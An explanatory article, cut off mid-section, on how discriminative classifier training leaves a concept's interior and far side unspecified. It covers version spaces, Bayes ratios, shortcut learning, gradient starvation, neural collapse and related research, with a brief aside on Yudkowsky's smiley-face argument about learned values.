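# Why discriminative training leaves the interior and far side of a concept unspecified

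## Concepts, labels and two ways to train a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of several classes. To build one, programmers usually collect examples, give each one a label that names its class, and run an algorithm that adjusts the function until its outputs agree with the labels. They make spam filters, medical image readers and the networks that score chatbots' answers this way.

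Programmers usually care about a concept, such as spam, tumour or good answer. Learning theory treats a concept C as a subset of X, the set of all possible inputs. The extent of C is everything in that subset, including members that nobody has seen or ever will. An input x has the label y = 1 if it belongs to C and y = 0 if it does not. A training set is therefore a finite list of facts about membership in a set that may be infinite, so a classifier can match every label in it and still differ from C on other inputs.

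### From scores to probabilities

Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, the logit. In the simplest model the logit of class j is a weighted sum of the input's features, o_j = w_j·x + b_j, and training sets the weights w_j and the constant b_j. A deep network does far more elaborate work beforehand but usually ends in the same kind of sum. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

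p(y = j | x) = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

The left-hand side, the probability of a class given an input, is the label probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 0.69 measures how strongly the classifier favors chicken over cat and dog, and a picture of a teapot would also get three probabilities that sum to one.

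Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(correct label | x)

The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and the size of each adjustment depends on the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the chicken picture, that difference is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. Once the model gives the right class 0.999, the difference is −0.001 and the example has almost no further effect, though the difference never quite reaches zero. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the loss keeps falling after the decision is right, and that if a linear model separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further without moving the boundary.

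### Discriminative and generative training

The procedure just described is discriminative training, which fits p(y | x), or some other score that separates the classes, without modelling the inputs. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 illustrate it with elephants and dogs. Given some features of each animal, an algorithm such as logistic regression (the two-class version of the softmax model) looks for a line that separates the elephants from the dogs. It then classifies a new animal by which side of the line it falls on, without describing what an elephant is like.

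A generative classifier starts with the animals. One model describes what elephants look like, p(x | elephant), a second describes dogs, p(x | dog), and the class priors p(y) record how common each kind is. Bayes' rule then produces the label probability:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the overall probability of the input, summed over the classes. Learning p(x | y) is more work than sorting requires. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quotes the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", and reports a prevailing consensus that discriminative classifiers are almost always preferable. The advice is reasonable for someone who wants only the label, but it skips p(x | y), which describes the members of the class. A good model of elephants and a good model of dogs would each give a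 teapot a tiny probability, whereas a line dividing elephants from dogs can only place the teapot on one side or the other.

### A number puzzle and the version space

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* contains a puzzle small enough to do by hand. Its author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and answers queries about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in. The numbers 4, 14 and 28 are out. Yudkowsky lists four rules that fit, and they agree on all seven answers. They part company over numbers that nobody asked about:

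| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | in | in | out |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | out | out | out |

Many other rules also fit. "Every number except 4, 14 and 28" classifies all seven correctly, but it also counts almost every even number as positive. Yudkowsky uses the puzzle to motivate conservative concepts, which are simple rules that cover the positive examples and as little else as possible.

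The set of all rules under consideration that agree with the labelled examples is the version space. If H is the collection of rules that the learner can consider, and the labelled examples are pairs (x_i, y_i), then

version space = {h in H : h(x_i) = y_i for every i}

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented an algorithm that keeps a representation of this whole set and removes candidates as new examples contradict them. Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, used the algorithm. In the puzzle, a label for 9 would remove two of the four rules in the table whether 9 was in or out, while learning that 6 is out would remove none.

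How much the labels determine depends heavily on H. Suppose that the numbers run only from 1 to 30 and that H contains every possible subset of them. Seven numbers have labels, and a rule can include any combination of the other 23, so 2^23 rules (about 8.4 million) fit the labels. Exactly half of these rules contain any given unlabelled number, such as 9 or 21. With no restriction on H and no preference among its members, the seven labels therefore carry no information about the other numbers. To generalise, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data.

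Training a neural network produces a single setting of the weights, not a list of all the rules that fit the labels. It also has to tolerate wrong labels, any one of which could empty a version space. The version space is still useful for asking what a set of labels leaves undetermined.

### Boundary, interior and far side

Take an invented classifier that sorts grapefruit from oranges by weight alone. The oranges in its training set weigh 130 to 250 grams, the grapefruit 300 to 500, and training has settled on this label probability:

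p(grapefruit | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 (x − 275)))

The probability is one half at 275 grams. This is the boundary, where a small change in the input flips the decision and a mistake or near-mistake produces a large correction during training.

The classifier gives a 400-gram object a probability of 0.998 of being a grapefruit. That weight lies in the interior, the part of the class well away from the boundary, where the trained classifier is already right and the loss is nearly flat. A 5-kilogram object gets a probability that a computer would print as 1. It lies on the far side, the region past the positive examples in the direction away from the negatives, where there are no data. No grapefruit weighs 5 kilograms, yet the classifier gives this object a higher probability than it gives any grapefruit in its training set.

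The classifier has two separate problems here. It uses only weight, which is not what makes something a grapefruit, so a 400-gram potato also gets 0.998. The 5-kilogram object shows the second problem, which is that nothing in the data marks the weight at which objects stop being grapefruits.

The number puzzle separates the question of features from the question of reach. The first is whether oddness or primeness makes 3, 5, 13 and 19 members, and 9 helps answer it because it is odd but not prime and lies among the positives. The second is whether the set ends at 19, and 21 helps answer that. Arbital uses −1 and 9^999, which are odd but otherwise quite unlike 3 or 19. A learner could get one question right and the other wrong, for example by finding the right feature but extending it too far.

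### What the standard guarantee covers

None of this stops classifiers from working, and learning theory can explain why. Suppose that someone draws n examples independently from a distribution D over inputs and labels them all correctly. Consider a rule whose error rate on D is greater than ε. The chance that it agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with all n is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). If H contains |H| rules, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most |H| exp(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule left in the version space has an error rate of at most

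ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With a million candidate rules, 1,000 examples and δ at 1%, the bound is about 1.8%. So it hardly matters which surviving rule the learner picks, as long as new inputs keep coming from D. For large neural networks, |H| is so large that the formula gives no useful bound, so engineers instead measure the error on examples held back from training, which also come from D.

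"Error rate" here means the probability of a mistake on a random input from D. Inputs outside the support of D, the region to which D gives probability, don't affect it. If D produces only whole numbers from 1 to 30, then "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers below 30" have the same error rate, and no number of further examples from D would separate them, although they disagree about infinitely many numbers. Inputs unlike those that D produces are called out-of-distribution, and the guarantee does not cover them. Even inside the support, the guarantee limits only the total error rate. An error rate of 1.8% could come from scattered mistakes or from misclassifying every member of one rare kind.

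Online learning drops the assumption about D. Inputs arrive one at a time from any source, including a hostile one, and the learner answers each before seeing the truth. For some classes of rules, the learner's mistakes over T rounds exceed those of the best single rule by no more than a constant times √T, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. But the bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, and one may fall on the decision that matters most. Letting the learner choose which inputs to have labelled can help if the remaining rules split fairly evenly on some input.

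### Why alignment theorists took up the problem

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence's recogniser would be more accurate than any human, and that the smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

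Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answered with two lists. The first is the training data, in which three smiles are labelled positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. The second contains things the machine meets later: another smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. The machine could count the molecular faces as smiles or exclude them, and either classification would agree with every training label. The data therefore do not determine which classification the machine adopts, which depends on how it performs induction, or which is correct, which depends on what its makers want. Hibbard's appeal to superhuman accuracy does not solve this problem, since a recogniser can classify every real face correctly and still either include or exclude the molecular ones.

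The essay also retells a well-known story about a classifier relying on the wrong feature. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classifies 100 held-back photographs perfectly but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days. The held-back photographs shared this pattern with the training set, so the same-distribution guarantee held, but it did not cover the Pentagon's tests. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true, so it illustrates this kind of failure but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

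The essay argues that labelled examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether switching off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage, was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, still breathing but with a ruined brain, so the considerations that people now argue over did not influence the labels. This case is harder than the number puzzle, which has a definite answer that the learner lacks, because the people doing the labelling may not have worked out their own answer yet.

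The counting argument from the number puzzle also underlies these examples, on a much larger scale. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into members and non-members. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

The essay has held up only in part. It called naive the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but networks trained on chess games now play competently. A current language model, asked whether a molecular smiley face is the sort of smile that people want more of, will answer that it is not. Critics conclude that counting the concepts that fit the data is a poor way to predict which one a network will learn. They are right about that, because a learner does not choose at random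 among those concepts, and its bias may match human concepts well. How well it matches them in any given case remains an open question, and the language model is an easy test because its training text includes a great deal of human discussion of what people value, and of this example. Hibbard's machine would have had only faces, voices and body language to learn from.

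## Why a correct label probability does not determine the concept

The counting argument depends on there being few labels and many rules that fit them. More labels would eliminate some of those rules but would not fully determine the concept. Suppose a classifier has seen so many examples that its label probability p(y | x) is exactly right for every input. Nobody could work out from that function alone what the members of a class are usually like, or whether a strange new input belongs to any of the classes.

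### Bayes' rule fixes only a ratio

Take two classes, + and −. Writing Bayes' rule for each and dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of the input, p(x):

p(+ | x) / p(− | x) = [p(x | +) / p(x | −)] × [p(+) / p(−)]

The left-hand side contains everything the classifier outputs. The right-hand side is the ratio of the two class densities, weighted by the class priors. A density is probability per unit of input, so it is high where members of the class are common. If the input x became a million times rarer in both classes, the ratio would stay the same, and so would the classifier's output.

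Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, give two complete descriptions of how inputs and labels occur together. The first uses the class prior and the density of each class, and the second uses the input density and the label probability. Either can be converted into the other without loss. Discriminative training fits the label probability but not the input density, so it produces only half of the second description.

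Anyone can fill in the missing half at will. Choose any input density m(x), and define

p(+) = ∫ p(+ | x) m(x) dx

p(x | +) = p(+ | x) m(x) / p(+)

and do the same for the negatives. Putting these densities and priors back into Bayes' rule gives

p(+ | x) m(x) / [p(+ | x) m(x) + p(− | x) m(x)] = p(+ | x)

because m(x) cancels and the two label probabilities sum to one. Every choice of m therefore describes a possible world in which this same classifier is perfect. The worlds differ in which positives are common, which are rare and which never occur. Someone who also knew the true m could recover both class densities, but discriminative training does not estimate m.

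Statisticians have known this for decades and mostly consider it an advantage. Zhang and Tan (2019) explain in *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models* that logistic regression is equivalent to assuming that the density of the positives is the density of the negatives multiplied by exp(β₀ + β₁·x). The method estimates β₀ and β₁ but allows the negatives to have any density. Zhang and Tan call this density an infinite-dimensional parameter because no finite list of numbers can specify it.

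Epidemiologists depend on this. In a case-control study they recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people and compare their past exposure to something such as tobacco smoke. Half the recruits may have a disease that affects one person in a thousand. *Inference for case-control studies with incident and prevalent cases* (2018) writes the density of exposure among the sick as p(sick | x) f(x) / π, where π is the share of the population that is sick and f is the density of exposure in the population. It leaves f unspecified, so this is the construction above with f in place of m. The paper cites a 1979 result by Prentice and Pyke that ordinary logistic regression, fitted as if the sample were drawn at random from the population, still estimates correctly how the odds of disease change with exposure. Not knowing f does no harm here, because the epidemiologist wants to know how much smoking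 raises those odds, not what a typical patient looks like.

### Two bell curves

A small example shows how far apart confidence and typicality can be. Let the positives follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, let the negatives follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation, and let half of all inputs be positive. The ratio of the two densities is

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

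which makes the label probability

p(+ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

The label probability is 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of the positive class, and 0.999999998 at x = 10. Yet x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the mean of the positives, and their density there is about 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 0.4 at the centre. The label probability is so high there because the density of negatives is even lower, about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

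If we keep the label probability but make the input density uniform from −10 to 10, half the inputs are still positive by symmetry, and the density of the positives becomes p(+ | x) / 10.

| x | p(+ given x), in both worlds | Density of positives, bell curves | Density of positives, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
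| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00013 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.100 |

With uniform inputs, x = 10 is as typical as any positive input, and slightly more typical than x = 1. If the inputs were instead concentrated in two narrow bumps around −10 and +10, x = 10 would be the standard case and x = 1 an outlier. Half the inputs are positive under all three input distributions, so the class priors would not distinguish them either. A histogram of the inputs would distinguish them, but the classifier's outputs cannot.

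### Which class, or any class at all

So far every input has come from one of the two classes. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs are strays that belong to neither, and that they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The other 99% are split evenly between positives and negatives.

At x = 10 the strays contribute 0.01 × 0.024, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, to the input density, while the positives contribute 0.495 × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The probability that this input is a positive is therefore about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the input almost surely belongs to neither class. At x = 1, including the strays lowers the probability of a positive only from 0.881 to 0.879. Positives and strays become equally likely at about x = 4.55, where the two-class label probability is already 0.9999.

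Even if only one input in a quadrillion were a stray, instead of 1%, an input at x = 10 would still be about 47 times more likely to be a stray than a positive. This result assumes that strays reach as far as 10, which is an assumption about the rest of the world that no labelled positive or negative could confirm.

The two-class classifier is still correct. If an input of 10 did come from one of the two classes, the odds would be 485 million to one that it was a positive. But the label probability of 0.999999998 only compares the two classes with each other, so it doesn't make the input almost certain to be a positive when it could have come from neither.

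Engineers often try to detect out-of-distribution inputs by checking how confident a classifier is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this approach confuses label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is correct, with doubt about whether the input comes from the known distribution at all. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has the features that separate the two. Almost any other feature would distinguish an airplane from both animals, but training on cats and dogs does not require the network to learn those features.

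Conversely, a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, show several objects, so more than one label would be right. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are unsure about these pictures, even though the pictures come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used this uncertainty to distinguish such pictures from images of unfamiliar classes, the detection score was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

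More data of the same kind will not determine the concept. One popular remedy is to estimate the uncertainty about the network's weights, on the theory that this uncertainty is greater for inputs far from the training data. But it shrinks towards zero everywhere as the number of training examples increases. Li and colleagues point out that if it were the right measure, no input would count as out-of-distribution for a model trained on unlimited data. In their test with three classes (airplane, dog and truck), detection of out-of-distribution inputs got worse as the training set grew.

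### What the loss leaves open

Everything above assumed a perfect label probability. Real training only lowers a loss, and the loss leaves further things undetermined.

A correct label probability does not determine the output where there are no data. The expected loss is an average over the input distribution, like the error rate in the standard guarantee, so all functions that agree on the support of that distribution have the same expected loss, even if their outputs differ elsewhere.

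Bell curves extend forever, so x = 10 lies inside the support of the example, but only about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ of the probability lies beyond 10. A classifier that was perfect up to that point and then dropped to p(+ | x) = 0.01 would raise its expected loss by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and it would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ random examples to expect one from beyond 10. If a logistic regression trained on this problem outputs 0.999999998 at x = 10, that is because its formula extends the pattern found near zero. Another kind of model could fit the same examples equally well and output something else there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that far from the data, one family of networks gives a single class a probability close to 1, while another gives all classes nearly equal probabilities.

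The logits are underdetermined even where there are plenty of data. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, and the amount added can also vary from input to input. For any function c(x),

exp(o_j + c(x)) / Σ_k exp(o_k + c(x)) = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

since the factor exp(c(x)) appears in every term and cancels. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) calls this an extra degree of freedom in softmax. It means that cross-entropy training constrains the differences between logits and not their level.

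In the bell-curve example, the logits x for positive and −x for negative give exactly the right label probability. Adding c(x) = −x²/2 to both gives

x − x²/2 = −(x − 1)²/2 + 1/2

−x − x²/2 = −(x + 1)²/2 + 1/2

which are the logarithms of the two class densities, apart from a constant. The two versions have identical losses on every possible data set. In the original version the positive logit is 1 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 10, so 10 looks like an outstanding positive. In the shifted version it is 0.5 at x = 1 and −40 at x = 10, so 10 looks hopeless. Anyone who treats a large logit as a sign of a good specimen is relying on a quantity that the training never set. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put this spare freedom to use by training the level of the logits to model the input density.

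Finally, training barely acts on examples that the classifier already gets right with high confidence, because each adjustment is proportional to p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class and 1 is its target. For a positive in the bell-curve example, the size of this factor is 0.5 at the boundary (x = 0), 0.12 at x = 1, 0.0025 at x = 3 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 10. About 240 million positives at x = 10 would together produce the same gradient on the logit as one at x = 0.

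The small gradient that remains also pushes in the same direction for every positive example, raising the positive logit relative to the negative one, however poor the specimen. A textbook grapefruit and a barely recognisable one both push the label probability towards 1, even though a person would rank them very differently.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, regard the fading gradient as a defect and add a bonus of log(1 − p) to the loss. The bonus changes the factor p − 1 to −1, so the factor is as large for a confidently correct example as for a wrong one. In practice they cap the bonus, which would otherwise go to minus infinity. They report better results in image classification, machine translation and out-of-distribution detection, so the change does affect what a network learns. But the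 bonus is still a function of the label probability. It rewards a wider gap between the classes, and if the input density changed while the labels stayed the same, each example would still have the same loss. The small gradients from easy examples also affect which features a network learns. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) argues that examples one feature already handles provide too little gradient for learning the others.

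### The choice still gets made

The derivation shows that the labels and the loss do not single out one function. The architecture and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) determine which function a training run produces, so a trained classifier is not arbitrary.

The best-understood case is a linear classifier on data that a straight line can separate. Infinitely many lines then classify every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that plain gradient descent always converges to the maximum-margin line, whose distance to the nearest training examples is as large as possible. The loss has no term for this distance. Gradient descent maximizes it because the gradient fades on well-classified examples, so late in training only the examples nearest the line noticeably affect its direction.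 The line keeps turning long after it classifies every example correctly, because after t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, while the distance from the final direction has shrunk only as 1/log t.

Different optimisers can produce different decision boundaries from the same training data. Suppose the training set has one positive at (2, 1) and one negative at (−2, −1), and the classifier scores an input by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a score above zero meaning positive. Gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights in proportion to the features, so they point along (2, 1). An optimiser that starts from zero but uses only the sign of each gradient moves both weights by equal amounts, so they point along (1, 1). Both classifiers label both training examples correctly, but they label the input (−1, 1.5) differently. Weights of (2, 1) give it a negative score, −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, while weights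 of (1, 1) give it a positive score, −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

Adam, a widely used neural network optimiser, behaves in both ways at different times. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size plus a small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). While the gradients are much larger than ε, the division cancels their size and leaves mostly their sign. Once the classifier is confident and the gradients have fallen well below ε, the division hardly changes their relative sizes, and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

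Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this change takes when Adam uses the full training set at every step and the step size shrinks. Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent fairly early, but the classifier stays close to the line produced by sign-like steps for far longer. The number of steps needed to move it a set amount towards gradient descent's line grows as a power of 1/ε if the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the step number, and exponentially if it shrinks as one over the step number. In the two-example problem, the classifier would label (−1, 1.5) positive at first and negative in the end, while labelling the training examples correctly throughout. They find that the late shift can improve or worsen accuracy on new inputs, depending on the data.

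Even the number of examples used at each step can affect which boundary a classifier learns. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) trained linear classifiers with Adam on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Using all ten points at each step led to the boundary that sign-like steps tend to produce, while using one point at a time led to a boundary closer to the one gradient descent finds.

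These preferences often help. Soudry and colleagues observe that most solutions that fit the training data perfectly would do badly on new inputs, but that the optimiser tends towards ones that do well. However, a large margin measures how cleanly a rule separates the two classes, not where either class ends. Both classifiers in the two-example problem give the input (200, 100) a score a hundred times higher than that of (2, 1), the only positive example in their training data. Any weights that classify (2, 1) correctly would do the same, because the score is linear and grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

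## What a classifier can ignore inside the class

The two-example problem had only two features, and both optimisers put weight on each of them. A photograph has thousands of features, and a network can often sort photographs correctly with a handful. Its training loss then approaches zero even if it has learned little about what the members of each class are like.

### One sufficient feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on new examples from the training distribution but fails on other data that the intended rule would handle. The paper demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort them by shape. Counting white pixels also works, because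 the moons are smaller, and so does checking the location. A simple three-layer network learned the location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the layout changed. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

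Once location or the hospital gives the right answer, the shrinking gradient does little to make the classifier learn anything else. For example, suppose every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features, a strong one equal to 3y and a weak one equal to y. Gradient descent on a logistic regression, starting from zero, moves the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. When the logit of a positive example reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so the strong feature contributes 4.5 and the weak one 0.5. By then the factor that scales each adjustment has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. Without the strong feature, the weak one would have had to contribute all 5. If the strong feature later has the wrong sign on such an example, the logit is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 98%.

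*Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength. It also reports an experiment with an ordinary two-layer network trained on two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network learned to rely on the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

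A harder test used coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while a network given the digits in grey reached 73.0%. Adding a penalty on large logits raised the test accuracy to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned colour, but with less confidence, and it also learned shape. The penalty's strength was chosen partly using the test images, so 68.4% is optimistic for a new problem. The result still shows that the coloured images contained enough information to learn the shapes.

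The problem has not gone away. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained standard networks on Waterbirds, a collection in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The networks classified 88.8% of the images correctly overall but only 32.2% in the worst combination of bird and background. (Generative classifiers did much better.)

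Starvation can also help when the easy feature remains reliable, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from fitting noise. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every move in the book right, so further training on the book won't teach it chess.

### Different images, same output

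Most networks discard information as they process an image, which makes it hard to see what they ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore built a network that discards nothing. It converts an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and it can convert any such list back into an image. The classification depends only on a small part of the list, the logits of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of common designs of the time.

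They then took the logits from one image and all the other numbers from a second, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. They also used a gradient search to find such pictures for ResNet-152, a conventional network, though the logits matched only approximately.

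The missing information was still inside the network. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one did not use, was even more accurate than the first. Jacobsen and colleagues explain this with an identity from information theory. If z_s stands for the logits and z_n for the unused numbers, then

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The left-hand side is the information that the image contains about its label. The first term on the right is the part that the logits contain, and the second is what the unused numbers add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training increases the first term. If one feature determines the label, that term reaches its maximum once the logits contain that feature, so lowering the loss doesn't require the logits to contain anything else about the class.

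To test this, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed which digit it was. A standard network made no errors on the training set. When they removed the pixel from the test images, leaving the digits intact, the network misclassified 73.8% of them. Random guessing would misclassify 90%. Their invertible network misclassified 57.1%. Adding a loss term that penalises class information in the unused numbers reduced this to 34.7%, still far above the normal error rate for handwritten digits.

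In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated model metamers for every stage of a network. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a given stage as a natural image or sound. They made each one by adjusting random noise until its activations matched at that stage, so the activations at later stages matched too. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks tested, people were worse at recognizing metamers from later stages, ending near chance, while the networks still classified them correctly. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, with metamers that sounded like noise.

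Class labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Feather and colleagues found almost the same thing in self-supervised networks. These learn without labels, for instance by giving similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. Five of the ten standard networks were trained on larger datasets, and their late-stage metamers were also unrecognisable. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network rather than required by the task.

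Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label for an image despite small changes designed to flip that label. Feather and colleagues found that this made metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages were still much harder to recognise than natural images. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that it could also do harm. Networks trained to resist changes up to a fixed size were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their label when a change of that size altered the image's true class. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns images built up from noise and the second concerns small edits to real images.

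### Fifty-one pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. They blanked out the pixels of each image that mattered least to the network's confidence, until only 5% remained, or about 51 pixels. One network classified 92.5% of the images correctly in both the full and masked test sets, and was slightly more confident about the masked images. Four people shown a sample of the masked images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. When the 51 pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing.

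On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a network needed on average only about 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with at least 90% confidence. Those pixels were often near the edges, away from the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they lay along the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the 51-pixel images, which reached 92.5% accuracy on test images masked in the same way. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. That is probably true, but the masking may account for some of the accuracy. The original network chose the pixels with the whole image available, so the choice could reveal which class it had picked.

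One network classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second network, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. The labels did not determine which evidence each network relied on.

### Every member at the same point

Training can also erase differences between the members of a class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. In the last layer before the logits, the activations of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means moved as far apart as possible, with equal lengths and equal angles between them. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/9.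 Each class's weight vector lined up with its class mean, and the classifier came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean. They called these changes together neural collapse.

The shape of the loss helps to explain why activations within a class collapse together. For two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the gap m is the correct logit minus the other one. This function is convex, so for a given average gap, the average loss is lowest when every member of the class has the same gap. If the collapse were complete, a textbook grapefruit and a barely recognisable one would have identical activations in the last layer, and nothing computed from that layer could rank them.

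Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial changes improved as the collapse progressed, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes the collapse as often beneficial. But Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it does not extend to test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training accompanied worse performance on test images or new tasks. A real network therefore keeps some variation between new members of a class, and the last layer shows little about how much variation the earlier layers keep.

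### Weights that separate and patterns that describe

All of these experiments concern what a network leaves out. A classifier's weights can also mislead in the opposite direction, by giving importance to something that has nothing to do with the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two sensors on a person's head:

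x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

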